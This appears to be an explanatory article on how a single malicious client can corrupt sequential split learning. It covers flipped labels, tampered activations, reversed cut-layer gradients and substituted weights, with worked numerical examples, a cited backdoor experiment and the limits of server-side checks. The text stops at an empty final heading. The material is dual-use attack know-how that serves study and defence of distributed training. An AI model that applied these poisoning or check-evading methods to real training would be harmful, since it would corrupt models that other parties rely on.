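# How one malicious client can disrupt sequential split learning

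## How sequential split learning works

Split learning trains one neural network on data that several parties, called clients, hold and cannot pool. Each client runs the network's layers up to a chosen cut on its own data, and a central server runs the remaining layers. The client sends the server only the output of its last layer, and the server sends back a gradient that the client uses to update its layers. Raw data, such as images or patient records, stays with the client. In the original, sequential form, clients train one at a time, and each starts from the previous client's trained layers. A malicious client can therefore tamper with weights that later clients inherit.

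Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, proposed the method for fields such as health care and finance, where labelled data are scarce and privacy obligations keep organisations from sharing them. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, adapted it to hospitals, including small screening centres that each collect few diagnostic images. Much of the method's appeal was that clients do little computation. In a comparison with 100 clients training an image classifier, Vepakomma and colleagues reported about 0.15 trillion operations per client, against 29.4 trillion under federated learning, where every client trains the whole network. Whether split learning also reduced network traffic depended on the number of clients. In a second comparison, it needed 6 gigabytes per client against federated learning's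 3 when there were 100 clients, but 1.2 against 2.4 when there were 500. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers the method's more recent use in further training existing language models.

### Loss, gradient and stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes supervised training as using examples that each pair an input x with a label y. The network turns x into an output, and a loss function ℓ measures how far that output is from the label. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small.

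The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For each weight it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂ℓ/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data before each step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch, and draws a new one for each step.

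Backpropagation, the usual way to find the derivatives, starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. Calculating the change to a layer's weights requires the layer's input from the forward pass and the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. Nothing else is needed from the layers above, so two machines can train one network together without showing each other their weights. Backpropagation does not check whether the labels are correct or the derivatives are genuine.

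### One mini-batch across the cut

Park, Quek and Seo (2025), in *Pigeon-SL*, a proposal for defending split learning against malicious clients, write the divided network as

f(x) = h(g(x; γ); φ)

Here g is the client half, with weights γ, and h is the server half, with weights φ. The layer where they meet is called the cut layer. Training on one mini-batch goes as follows.

1. The client runs its inputs through the client half and sends the results, the activations a = g(x; γ), to the server together with the labels y. Many papers call the activations "smashed data".
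2. The server runs the activations through its own half, obtains the prediction h(a; φ), and computes the loss from the prediction and the label.
3. The server works backwards through its layers. This yields the gradient for its own weights, ∂ℓ/∂φ, and the cut-layer gradient, ∂ℓ/∂a. The server sends the cut-layer gradient to the client and updates φ ← φ − η · ∂ℓ/∂φ.
4. The client carries on backwards from the cut-layer gradient. The chain rule gives ∂ℓ/∂γ as the product of ∂a/∂γ, which the client can compute alone, and ∂ℓ/∂a, which it has just received. It updates γ ← γ − η · ∂ℓ/∂γ.

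When a mini-batch has several examples, both sides average their gradients over them. The order of operations in step 3 matters slightly. In the pseudocode in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Split Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Li and Lyu, 2023), the server computes and sends the cut-layer gradient before it updates φ, so both halves compute their updates from the same parameter values, as they would on one machine.

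Gupta and Raskar based their case for the method on that equivalence, arguing by induction that split training produces the same weights as ordinary training if the initial weights agree and the data arrive in the same order. Their experiments were consistent with this, with accuracy of 99.20 per cent against 99.18 on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and 92.43 against 92.45 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The condition about order matters because a single machine would normally shuffle all the data together, whereas in sequential split learning the data arrive client by client. In *SLPerf*, a benchmark of split-learning variants, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured 90.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every client held a similar mix of classes. Accuracy fell to 34.2 per cent under their most uneven division of classes between clients, even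 though every client was honest.

### Turns, rounds and the hand-over

In each turn, a client trains on a series of mini-batches, and a round is complete when every client has had one turn. In the MNIST experiments of Park and colleagues, each of 12 clients holds 5,000 images and makes 79 updates per turn on mini-batches of 64, roughly one pass through its data. A round therefore consists of 948 updates to each half of the model. Gupta and Raskar cycle through the clients in a fixed order, while Li and Lyu draw a new random order at the start of each round.

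When a turn ends, the server half φ stays on the server, and the next client trains against it. The client half γ must be passed on, so in the hand-over client m + 1 replaces its own γ with the γ that client m ended on. Gupta and Raskar gave two ways of doing this.

- In the peer-to-peer mode the server tells the new client the address of the client that trained last, and the new client downloads the weights from there.
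- In the centralised mode the outgoing client uploads the weights to the server or to a third party, and the next client fetches them.

Clients send the weights γ encrypted in both modes, and the result of training is the same. The encryption protects privacy because a server with access to γ could train a decoder that turns activations back into something like the original inputs. It also prevents a server that only stores the file from inspecting what one client passes to the next. After the last turn, all the clients receive the final client's γ and use it for prediction, as *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing to Enhance Client-side Data Privacy* (2022) describes.

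Some split learning systems skip the hand-over. *Detailed comparison of communication efficiency of split learning and federated learning* (2019) lists a second approach in which clients take turns with the server but never synchronise their weights. *Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning* (2021) treats this approach as the standard form, with n different client halves and one server half. Clients in such a system can affect one another only through φ, whereas clients that use the hand-over also share γ.

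### The U-shaped version

The ordinary version keeps inputs private but gives the server the labels, and in medicine the label may be the diagnosis. Both 2018 papers offer the same remedy, which is to bend the network round so that its last layers also sit with the client. The client then holds a head (the first layers, γ) and a tail (the last layers, with weights ψ), while the server keeps the middle:

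f(x) = t(h(g(x; γ); φ); ψ)

*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) describes the training step in this arrangement. The paper is about backdoors, which are planted behaviours that make a model give a chosen wrong answer when an input contains a trigger. The client sends the head's activations to the server, which passes them through its layers and returns the result. The client runs that result through the tail and computes the loss by comparing the output with its own labels. It then works backwards through the tail and sends the server a gradient for the server's last layer. The server continues backwards through the middle, updates φ, and returns the cut-layer gradient so that the client can update the head. At the end of its turn, the client hands over the head and tail together.

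Privacy improves because labels never leave the client. But the server no longer computes the loss, and it has to rely on the client for the gradient it uses in its own update. Rieger and colleagues consider this the more dangerous version because a malicious client can manipulate the loss however it likes.

### Federated averaging

Federated learning is the better-known way to train on data spread across clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Each round, the server sends the current weights w of the whole model to a selection of clients. Each client k trains its copy on its own data, in parallel with the others, and returns its new weights wₖ. The server then sets w to the weighted average Σ (nₖ/n) · wₖ, where nₖ is the number of examples client k holds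 and n is the total. Averaging depends on the common starting point. In the paper's experiments, averaging two digit classifiers trained from different random weights gave a model that performed badly, while averaging two trained from the same weights gave a model with a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. In sequential split learning, each client instead starts from the previous client's result, and no averaging follows. SplitFed is a hybrid in which clients train split models in parallel and a server averages their client halves.

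### What a malicious client controls

The threat model has one malicious client and an honest server. The server follows the protocol, and its operator wants a good model. Rieger and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the operator is identifiable and has a reputation to lose, while the clients may be anonymous phones. Their attacker may control almost half of the clients, but here it controls only one, the minimum. The malicious client may send false messages or weights whenever the protocol requires it to send true ones.

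The server receives activations instead of raw data. In the MNIST network of Park and colleagues, for example, it gets 32 numbers in place of a 784-pixel image. Without the raw data, the server cannot check whether a label is right, as Khan and Michalas (2025) note in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks on split learning. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, list the lack of robust ways to verify training integrity among split learning's general limitations.

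| Message or weight | Ordinary version | U-shaped version |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Client chooses them; server never sees them | Same |
| Activations at the first cut | Client sends them to the server | Same |
| Labels | Client sends them to the server | Client keeps them and uses them in its own loss |
| Loss | Server computes it | Client computes it and can change its formula |
| Gradient for the server's last layer | Server computes it | Client sends it to the server |
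| Cut-layer gradient | Server sends it; client can alter it before use | Same |
| First layers, γ | Client updates them and hands them over | Same |
| Last layers | Server holds them as part of φ | Client updates them (ψ) and hands them over |

The client has no direct access to φ in either version. It can change the server's weights only through what it sends.

Park and colleagues focus on three attacks. In label flipping, the client sends wrong labels with honest activations. In activation tampering, it sends distorted activations. Both corrupt the server's update directly. In gradient tampering, the client alters the cut-layer gradient it receives and uses the altered version to update γ, which corrupts the client half of the model. A client could also skip training and hand over weights of its own choosing, which Park and colleagues consider a separate threat.

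In the U-shaped version, the client doesn't send its labels to the server. A client that flips labels instead computes its loss against the wrong ones and sends the server a gradient that points the wrong way. Label flipping isn't possible in the form of split learning that Khan and Michalas describe, where the client holds the features and the server holds the labels.

### A network with two weights

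The smallest network that has a cut has one weight on each side of it:

f(x) = φγx

The client half multiplies the input by γ, and the server half multiplies the result by φ. The only training example has input x = 1 and target 1, so the loss is ½(φγ − 1)². Both weights start at 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss is zero whenever φγ = 1, so the best value for each weight depends on the other. For example, weights of 0.5 and 2 work as well as 1 and 1.

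In an honest step, the client computes the activation 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and sends it to the server with the label 1. The server multiplies the activation by φ and gets an output of 0.64, which is 0.36 too low, so the loss is 0.0648. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −0.36. To get the gradient for φ, the server multiplies this derivative by the activation: −0.36 × 0.8 = −0.288. To get the cut-layer gradient, it multiplies the derivative by φ, which is also 0.8, and gets −0.288 again. It sends the cut-layer gradient to the client and updates φ to 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.288 = 0.8288. The client multiplies the cut-layer gradient by its input, 1, and updates γ to 0.8288 as well.

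The output is now 0.8288 × 0.8288 ≈ 0.687, up from 0.64, and the loss has fallen from 0.0648 to 0.0490. If the turn ends here and the next client holds the same example, it receives γ = 0.8288 and trains against φ = 0.8288. Its honest step raises both weights to about 0.8547 and the output to 0.731.

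## What false activations and labels do to the server's layers

Activation tampering and label flipping both corrupt the server's weights φ through its gradient formula. In activation tampering, which Shabbir and colleagues call embedding poisoning, the server receives a false vector a′ instead of the true a and trains on it as usual.

### The gradient for one server layer

The server's first layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b:

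z = Wa + b

The layer's error signal, δ = ∂ℓ/∂z, has one entry for each of its outputs: the rate at which the loss would rise if that output rose. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is

∂ℓ/∂W = δaᵀ

This is an outer product, a table whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢaⱼ. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) summarizes it as "gradient = error × input". *The Outer Product Structure of Neural Network Derivatives* (2018) derives it for every layer of a standard feedforward network and shows that it holds for any loss function. In Park and colleagues' MNIST network, the server half is a single layer, so the table has ten rows, one per digit, and 32 columns, one per activation.

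When the client sends a′, the gradient becomes δ′a′ᵀ. The false vector enters directly, as the second factor, and again through δ′, which the server computes from its prediction for a′. The total distortion splits accordingly:

δ′a′ᵀ − δaᵀ = δ(a′ − a)ᵀ + (δ′ − δ)a′ᵀ

The first term pairs the right error with the wrong input. The second comes from the wrong error.

The distortion spreads further when the server has more layers. The second layer's input is the first layer's output, which now derives from a′, and so on up to the prediction. During backpropagation, the server computes each layer's error signal by multiplying the error signals of the layer above by the connection weights, then by the slope of the layer's own activation function. Those slopes also depend on a′. Every server layer therefore receives an update for an input that no real data produced. In the CIFAR-10 network of Park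 and colleagues, the server has three layers, with 128, 64 and 10 units.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in pipeline-parallel training, where different machines hold successive groups of layers. False activations at one layer change the forward pass in all later layers and the backward pass in every layer, whereas a false gradient affects only the layers before it.

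A result about linear layers shows how one false step affects later predictions. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the trained weights as the initial weights plus one outer product for every training input. For a later activation vector v, a false step has therefore added this to the first layer's output:

−η(a′ · v)δ′

The dot product a′ · v measures how much the two vectors overlap. If they are perpendicular, the weight changes from the false step do not affect the layer's output for v. False activations that resemble real ones can therefore do more damage than ones unlike anything in the data.

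### When a step raises the true loss

A distorted gradient can still be useful. Let L be the average loss on honest data, G its gradient, and G′ the gradient that the server and client actually use. The step changes the weights by −ηG′, and for a small step

change in L ≈ −η⟨G, G′⟩

The inner product ⟨G, G′⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The loss falls when this sum is positive, which means the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and rises when it is negative, which means they point in opposing directions.

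Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use this approximation to trace how individual training examples affect a prediction. On an MNIST classifier, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. That training involved no attacker, and the approximation becomes less reliable as steps get larger. A large enough step can raise the loss even when the inner product is zero or positive.

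The direction of the distortion matters more than its size. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argues this for parallel training, where many defences guarantee only that the gradient used stays within some distance of the true one. As training converges, the true gradient approaches zero, so a small distortion is enough to reverse the direction. Likewise, when a server trains on one client at a time, a malicious client needs to change less late in training to turn a helpful step into a harmful one.

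For a single example and a single weight matrix, the inner product factorises:

⟨δaᵀ, δ′a′ᵀ⟩ = (δ · δ′)(a · a′)

The step harms that example when exactly one of the two factors is negative. Tampering with activations can change both factors, while flipping labels leaves a′ = a and changes only the error signal.

### Noise, systematic distortion and flipped labels

In a classifier, the server usually converts its final outputs into a probability for each class and applies the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the labelled class. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive the error signal at the output layer:

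δ = p − y

The list of probabilities is p, and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. In δ = p − y, the entry for the labelled class is never positive, and the other entries are never negative. If the client sends false activations with the true label, p changes but these signs do not, so δ · δ′ cannot be negative. When the server half is a single layer, whether its weight update harms the example depends only on a · a′.

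In the simulations of Park and colleagues, the malicious client adds random noise by sending 0.1a + 0.9r, where a is the honest activation vector and r is a random vector of the same length. In 32 dimensions, r is usually close to perpendicular to a. The mixture points against a in roughly a quarter of cases and weakly along it in the rest. Averaging over a mini-batch of 64 cancels much of the random part.

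Replacing activations with noise can still do lasting damage, because the noise carries no information about the labels. The best prediction from pure noise is the same for every input, so training on it pushes the weights towards values that ignore the activations. Adding noise to the full honest vector is milder, since the honest part remains. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that this did far less harm than replacing activations with random values.

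**Systematic distortion.** If the client makes the same kind of change every time, the errors add up over a mini-batch instead of cancelling. Sending a′ = −a makes a · a′ negative for every example. The client can also send the activations of a real 7 with the label 3. The server then receives the same data as if the client had flipped the label of a 7 to 3, so it cannot distinguish the two attacks.

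The direction of one step does not show which attack does the most harm over a whole run. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' language-model experiments, replacing the activations with random values raised the final loss much more than reversing their sign.

**Flipped labels.** Suppose the image is a 3, and the server gives class 3 a probability of 0.91 and each other digit 0.01. Park and colleagues' attack shifts every label by three places, so the client labels the image 6.

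| Class | Honest error signal | Error signal with label 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Flipping the label reverses the sign of two entries in the error signal and leaves the other eight unchanged. The inner product of the false and honest error signals is −0.091, so the step raises the loss on this image under its true label. The false signal is also about 14 times as long as the honest one. An accurate model produces small errors on honest examples and large ones on flipped examples, so each flipped label has more influence as training succeeds. Jebreel and colleagues, whose attack relabels one class as another, also expect the errors for those two classes to stay large while the others shrink. The shift by three replaces every digit's examples with another digit's, so the contradiction affects all ten rows of the output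 layer.

A flipped label does not always hurt. If the model assigns a probability of 0.91 to a third class, such as 8, training on either the true or the false label lowers that probability, and the inner product is positive. A step on the flipped label then helps slightly on this image, even though it also raises the probability of the wrong digit.

The entries of p − y lie between −1 and 1, which limits the size of the error signal a flipped label can produce. Activations have no such limit unless the last layer of the client half imposes one. A client that multiplies its activations by 100 can make the gradient for the server's first layer about 100 times as large. In the U-shaped version, the client can also choose the size of the error signal that starts the server's backward pass.

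### The gradient that returns to the client

The server also uses its error signal to compute the cut-layer gradient, ∂ℓ/∂a = Wᵀδ. When a malicious client tampers with the activations, the server returns Wᵀδ′ instead. This is the correct derivative of the loss at a′, but the client's half of the model never produced a′.

The client updates γ by multiplying the returned gradient by ∂a/∂γ, which it computes from its real input x. The returned gradient was computed at the false activations, but ∂a/∂γ is the derivative of the honest ones. Their product is generally not the gradient of the honest loss, so γ can move in a wrong direction even if the client applies the returned gradient faithfully.

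Label flipping has a more orderly effect because both factors belong to the same activations. The client half receives the exact gradient for the wrong label, so it learns features that help the server half predict that label.

### Activation tampering in the two-weight network

The network f(x) = φγx again has both weights at 0.8, an input and target of 1, and a learning rate of 0.1. This time the client sends an activation of −0.8 instead of 0.8, with the correct label.

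The server outputs 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.64, which is 1.64 below the target, compared with 0.36 in the honest case. The gradient for φ is −1.64 × (−0.8) = 1.312, so φ falls to 0.8 − 0.1312 = 0.6688. The cut-layer gradient is −1.64 × 0.8 = −1.312. If the client applies it, γ rises to 0.9312.

| Step | φ | γ | Output on the honest input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.0648 |
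| Honest step | 0.8288 | 0.8288 | 0.687 | 0.0490 |
| Client sends −0.8 and applies the returned gradient | 0.6688 | 0.9312 | 0.623 | 0.0711 |
| Client sends −0.8 and leaves γ unchanged | 0.6688 | 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.1081 |

The client does more damage if it doesn't update γ, because a rise in γ partly makes up for the fall in φ. The false error has the right sign, since the honest output is also too low, but it is more than four times too large. To update γ, the client multiplies this error by φ and the real input, which are both positive, so γ rises as it should, but by more than in an honest update. To update φ, the server multiplies the same error by the false activation, which is negative, so φ falls when it should rise.

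The inner product leads to the same conclusion. The true gradient for (φ, γ) is (−0.288, −0.288), and the gradient used is (1.312, −1.312). Their inner product is zero, so the approximation predicts no change in loss. The loss actually rises from 0.0648 to 0.0711 because the step is too large for the approximation to be exact. With γ unchanged, the gradient used is (1.312, 0) and the inner product is −0.378. The predicted rise is 0.038, close to the actual 0.043.

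The cancellation is exact only because the two weights started equal. If γ had started larger than φ, the attack would have raised the loss to first order as well. If φ had started larger, the improvement to γ would have outweighed the damage to φ for a small enough step.

Repetition makes the attack much worse. Suppose the client freezes γ at 0.8 and sends −0.8 for 79 steps, the length of one turn in the MNIST experiments of Park and colleagues. The server half learns to turn −0.8 into 1, and φ ends at about −1.24. On the honest activation, the output is then about −0.99 instead of 1. Yet the loss the server computes during the turn falls from 1.34 almost to zero, because φ now fits the false activations.

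Random signs have a smaller effect. If the client sends 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, one step takes φ to 0.8288 or 0.6688. The average, 0.7488, is closer to zero than the starting value. In larger networks, noise likewise pulls the server's layers towards ignoring the activations.

### What the server can check

The server can inspect every message, and some false activations are easy to reject. If the client half ends in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, activations from an honest client are never negative. A range check would then reject the −0.8 in the example and most random vectors drawn from a normal distribution, but a malicious client that knows the rule can keep its false values within the range.

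Limiting the norm (length) of the activation vector prevents a client from enlarging the server's update by scaling up its activations, but does little to stop the client from changing the vector's direction. The vectors −a and a have the same norm, and Park and colleagues' mixture of noise and honest activations is typically only about 9 per cent shorter than the original.

The server can also compare activations that carry the same label. *HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) connects each activation vector to its nearest neighbours and looks for unusual groups. In its SplitFed experiments, poisoned activations tended to form dense clusters with few links to benign ones. A server in sequential training has fewer comparable activations, because only one client is active at a time and the client half has changed since earlier clients sent theirs. An honest client with unusual data may also stand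 out.

Checking the activations alone cannot detect flipped labels. These labels may cause a high loss, but so may honest examples that are difficult or belong to a class the model has rarely been trained on. The loss can also stop being a useful warning during the turn, as in the 79-step example, where it starts high and then falls as the server half adapts to the attack.

The server cannot conclusively check the activations by recomputing a = g(x; γ) and comparing the result with what the client sent, because it does not have x. When clients encrypt the hand-over, it does not have γ either. Working backwards from the activations to an input would not show that the client holds that input, because many inputs can give the same activations.

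Cryptography may offer a way to check the client's activations without seeing the input. *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (2025) combines split learning with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private data. Such a proof could show that the activations came from running some input through the agreed client half, but not that the input was genuine or the label correct. Khan and Michalas describe an attack that the proof would not detect, in which the client slightly alters its inputs, keeps their correct labels and then follows the protocol exactly.

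## What altered gradients do to the client's layers

A client can send honest activations with correct labels and still do damage by altering the cut-layer gradient it gets back. In ordinary split learning, the server computes the true loss, updates φ with the true gradient and returns the true ∂ℓ/∂a. The client then distorts ∂ℓ/∂a and uses the result to update γ, so the damage starts in weights the server does not hold.

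### From the cut-layer gradient to both halves

The client's update is linear in the cut-layer gradient. Doubling this gradient doubles the update, and reversing its sign moves every weight in the client half as far as it would have moved, but in the opposite direction. In Park and colleagues' simulation of gradient tampering, the malicious client replaces ∂ℓ/∂a with −∂ℓ/∂a for every example in the mini-batch and otherwise runs backpropagation as usual, so γ is updated by gradient ascent on the loss instead of descent.

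The damage reaches φ with the next mini-batch, when the client runs new inputs through its worsened layers and the server trains on the resulting activations. The server's gradient is still correct for the current network, but φ is adapting to features that the client makes less useful with every step.

Some training methods reverse gradients on purpose. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a gradient reversal layer, which leaves activations unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative constant on the backward pass. It sits beneath a classifier that learns to tell which of two datasets an example came from, so the layers below learn features that make this classifier fail. A second classifier, trained on the real task with an unreversed gradient, keeps the features useful. A malicious client in split learning reverses the only gradient,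 so no unreversed gradient remains to keep the features useful.

### When reversal raises the loss

Write ∇φ and ∇γ for the gradients of the true loss L with respect to the two halves. The true gradient of the whole network is (∇φ, ∇γ), and the gradient that the server and client actually use is (∇φ, −∇γ). Their inner product is ‖∇φ‖² − ‖∇γ‖², where the double bars stand for the norm, so for a small step

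change in L ≈ −η‖∇φ‖² + η‖∇γ‖²

The server's honest update lowers the loss by the first term, and the client's reversed update raises it by the second. To first order, the loss rises only if the client half has the larger gradient norm. If the norms are equal, learning stalls. If the server half's norm is larger, the loss still falls, but by 2η‖∇γ‖² less than with an honest client.

The formula applies to plain sign reversal with the same learning rate on both sides. Since the client carries out its own update, it can also multiply the reversed gradient by a number c. The second term then becomes cη‖∇γ‖², so the client can raise the loss by choosing c greater than ‖∇φ‖²/‖∇γ‖².

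The squared gradient norm of the whole network is the sum of the squared norms of its layers. For given weights, moving the cut deeper shifts layers from the server's share of this fixed total to the client's. Plain reversal raises the loss when the client's share is more than half. In a chain of n equal weights, every weight has the same gradient, so the client needs to hold more than n/2 of them. Gradients in real networks are less even, so the client's share of the weights can be a poor guide to its share of the squared gradient. In the ResNet-18 image classifier that Rieger and colleagues use, the client's first layers contain 9,536 of 11.2 million weights but may account for a much larger share of the squared gradient.

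Experiments with SplitFed, the hybrid that averages client halves, found an effect in the direction the formula predicts. Wan, Ning and colleagues (*MISA*, 2023) moved the cut from the first to the fourth convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, giving clients more layers, and every attack they tried became stronger. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023) likewise found that poisoned data had little effect on overall accuracy when clients held few layers. Neither paper tested sign reversal at the cut, so this support is indirect.

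A client that replaces the cut-layer gradient with zeros leaves γ unchanged while φ keeps improving. On average, random values with a mean of zero also have no first-order effect on the loss through γ, but they still move γ randomly, and large values can ruin it.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tried such changes to the gradients passed between groups of layers in a language model with 0.6 billion weights. Without an attack or a defence, the final validation loss was 3.821.

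| False gradient | Final validation loss |
|---|---|
| Sign reversed | 3.893 |
| All zeros | 3.942 |
| Random values | 9.595 |
| Gradient from 100 steps earlier | 10.157 |
| All ones | 10.630 |

Genuine gradients of this kind are orders of magnitude smaller than activations, so replacing them with random values or 1s produced very large false updates. Size probably doesn't fully explain the harm, because old gradients did just as much.

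The low figure for sign reversal is a poor guide to its effect in sequential split learning. In this experiment, a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, and the system averaged their updates with those of honest workers training copies of the same layers. Reversing a minority of the gradients makes the average smaller but doesn't reverse its direction. In sequential training, only one client updates γ at a time, so a malicious client's reversed gradient takes full effect.

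### Three networks with the same output

In the two-weight network f(x) = φγx, the input and target are 1, and the learning rate is again 0.1. The gradient for φ is the error times γ, and the gradient for γ is the error times φ, so the half with the smaller weight has the larger gradient. Three pairs of weights all give an output of 0.64 and a loss of 0.0648, but they respond differently to the same attack.

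| Start | Output after an honest step | Output if γ stays frozen | Output after reversal | Loss after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, φ = 1.28 | 0.709 | 0.649 | 0.589 | 0.0844 |
| γ = 0.8, φ = 0.8 | 0.687 | 0.663 | 0.639 | 0.0651 |
| γ = 1.28, φ = 0.5 | 0.709 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.0483 |

From the first start, the server sends the client a cut-layer gradient of −0.36 × 1.28 ≈ −0.461. The client reverses it, which lowers γ from 0.5 to 0.454. The server's honest update raises φ only from 1.28 to 1.298, so the output falls. From the last start, the same attack lowers γ from 1.28 to 1.262, but φ rises from 0.5 to 0.546 and the network improves despite the attack. If the client also multiplies the reversed gradient by ten, γ drops to 1.10 and the output drops to 0.601.

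Honest training doesn't turn one of these starts into another. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers, so φ² − γ² stays constant in the two-weight network. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that this rule is exact when scaling a layer's input scales its output by the same factor, and measures how far other networks depart from it. When the initial weights are small, the difference in squared norms is small too, so the layers end up with similar norms. The balanced start is therefore typical, and a single reversed step from it does almost nothing.

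Reversing the sign of the client's gradient does more damage over repeated steps. Small steps then preserve the sum φ² + γ² instead of the difference, so the pair of weights moves around a circle. From the balanced start, the output falls only from 0.640 to 0.639 in the first step, but it is below zero after 16 steps. Over those 16 steps, the loss the server computes rises from 0.065 to 0.58. This loss measures the damage accurately, unlike the loss under the false activations described earlier, which φ learned to fit.

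From the starting point with γ = 1.28, the attack helps at first. The output climbs to about 0.95 after nearly 40 steps, when the two weights are equal, and then falls. By the end of a 79-step turn it is back to roughly 0.64, so the client's turn has not improved the model.

### False gradients in the U-shaped version

In the U-shaped version, the server starts its backward pass from a gradient the client sends. A false gradient therefore enters the server's update immediately, and the client doesn't need to tamper with γ.

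Backpropagation through the server's layers is linear in the gradient that arrives from above. If the client reverses that gradient, the server reverses its whole update to φ and returns a reversed cut-layer gradient. If the client uses that gradient as it stands and reverses the update to its last layers, ψ, as well, the change in loss is

change in L ≈ η‖∇φ‖² + η‖∇γ‖² + η‖∇ψ‖²

No unaltered gradient term remains to offset the damage, so a small enough step increases the loss wherever the model is split, unless the gradient is already zero.

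Suppose the client's last layer in the two-weight network passes the output through unchanged. The honest gradient is −0.36, but the client sends 0.36. From the balanced start, both weights fall to 0.7712 and the output falls to 0.595, compared with 0.639 in the ordinary version. If the client sends 3.6 instead, both weights fall to 0.512 and the output falls to 0.262 in one step.

With plain gradient descent, choosing the size of this gradient amounts to setting the server's learning rate. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) describes a privacy attack that uses this control. The malicious client wants to train a generator, a network that produces imitation data, by using the shared model to judge its output without changing the model. It scales down the gradient it sends, so the server's weights barely move, and scales up the gradient it receives. A client that only wanted to stall learning could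 also scale down the gradient it sends. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, would cancel much of a constant scaling but would not correct a reversed sign.

An experiment by Rieger and colleagues suggests how much an attack on U-shaped split learning can depend on reaching φ. They planted a backdoor that made a CIFAR-10 classifier label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. With two malicious clients out of ten, it worked on 59.3 per cent of such images. When the malicious clients instead used the poisoned batches to train only their last layers and withheld the resulting gradients from the server, the backdoor worked on none of the images, even without a defence. The experiment tested a hidden behaviour, and an attack that lowers general accuracy may depend less on the server's layers.

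Inspecting activations does not protect the server against this attack. *SecureSplit* (2026) adapts its defence to U-shaped training by filtering the activations that clients send from their first layers. A client can send honest activations through such a filter and then return a false gradient from its last layers.

### Handing over different weights

A malicious client can also behave correctly throughout its turn and then hand over weights other than the ones it trained. Rieger and colleagues point out that the client can replace the values entirely. In the ordinary version it can replace γ, and in the U-shaped version both γ and ψ.

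Substitution differs from gradient tampering mainly in its timing. Tampering worsens the activations during the turn, so φ has the rest of the turn to adjust and the server can watch the loss rise. A client that substitutes weights does so at the end, when φ has just adapted to a client half that the next client will never receive. The server has by then recorded a normal turn, perhaps a very good one. The client can also move γ any distance at once, without working through gradients or a learning rate.

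Suppose honest training of the two-weight network has reached γ = 1 and φ = 1, where the loss is zero. If the client then hands over γ = −1, the output becomes −1 and the loss rises to 2. This happens because the new γ doesn't match the φ on the server. The same γ would give zero loss with φ = −1.

Larger networks allow substitutions that are harder to notice. In the MNIST network of Park and colleagues, a client could keep every trained weight and change only the order of the 32 units at the cut layer. The weights would keep the same values and norm, and a server half with its columns reordered to match would make identical predictions. But the existing φ would multiply each activation by weights learned for another unit. Handing over genuine weights from an earlier round would create a milder mismatch of the same kind.

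Wan and colleagues measured how much such mismatches can reduce accuracy, though in SplitFed, not sequential training. Twenty of their 100 clients were malicious and sent distorted activations to corrupt the server half and false weights to corrupt the averaged client half. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points under three aggregation rules designed to limit the influence of outlying updates.

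| Aggregation rule | Server half attacked | Client half attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.56 | 22.66 | 37.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.57 | 29.96 | 32.97 |
| Krum | 5.90 | 4.82 | 15.19 |

Under the median and Krum, attacking both halves lowered accuracy by more than the two separate attacks added together. Wan and colleagues attribute this to misalignment between the halves. Under the trimmed mean, the drop was slightly smaller than the sum, so the effect depends on how the system combines updates.

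In sequential training, substitution can also defeat a check that the server makes before the hand-over. Park and colleagues consider a server that tests the model on shared examples at the end of a round, using activations that the last client computes. A malicious last client can compute these activations with its properly trained γ, pass the test with a low loss, and then send different weights to the next client. The server can catch this only by checking the weights that the next client receives.

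## How the damage passes to later clients and how much they undo

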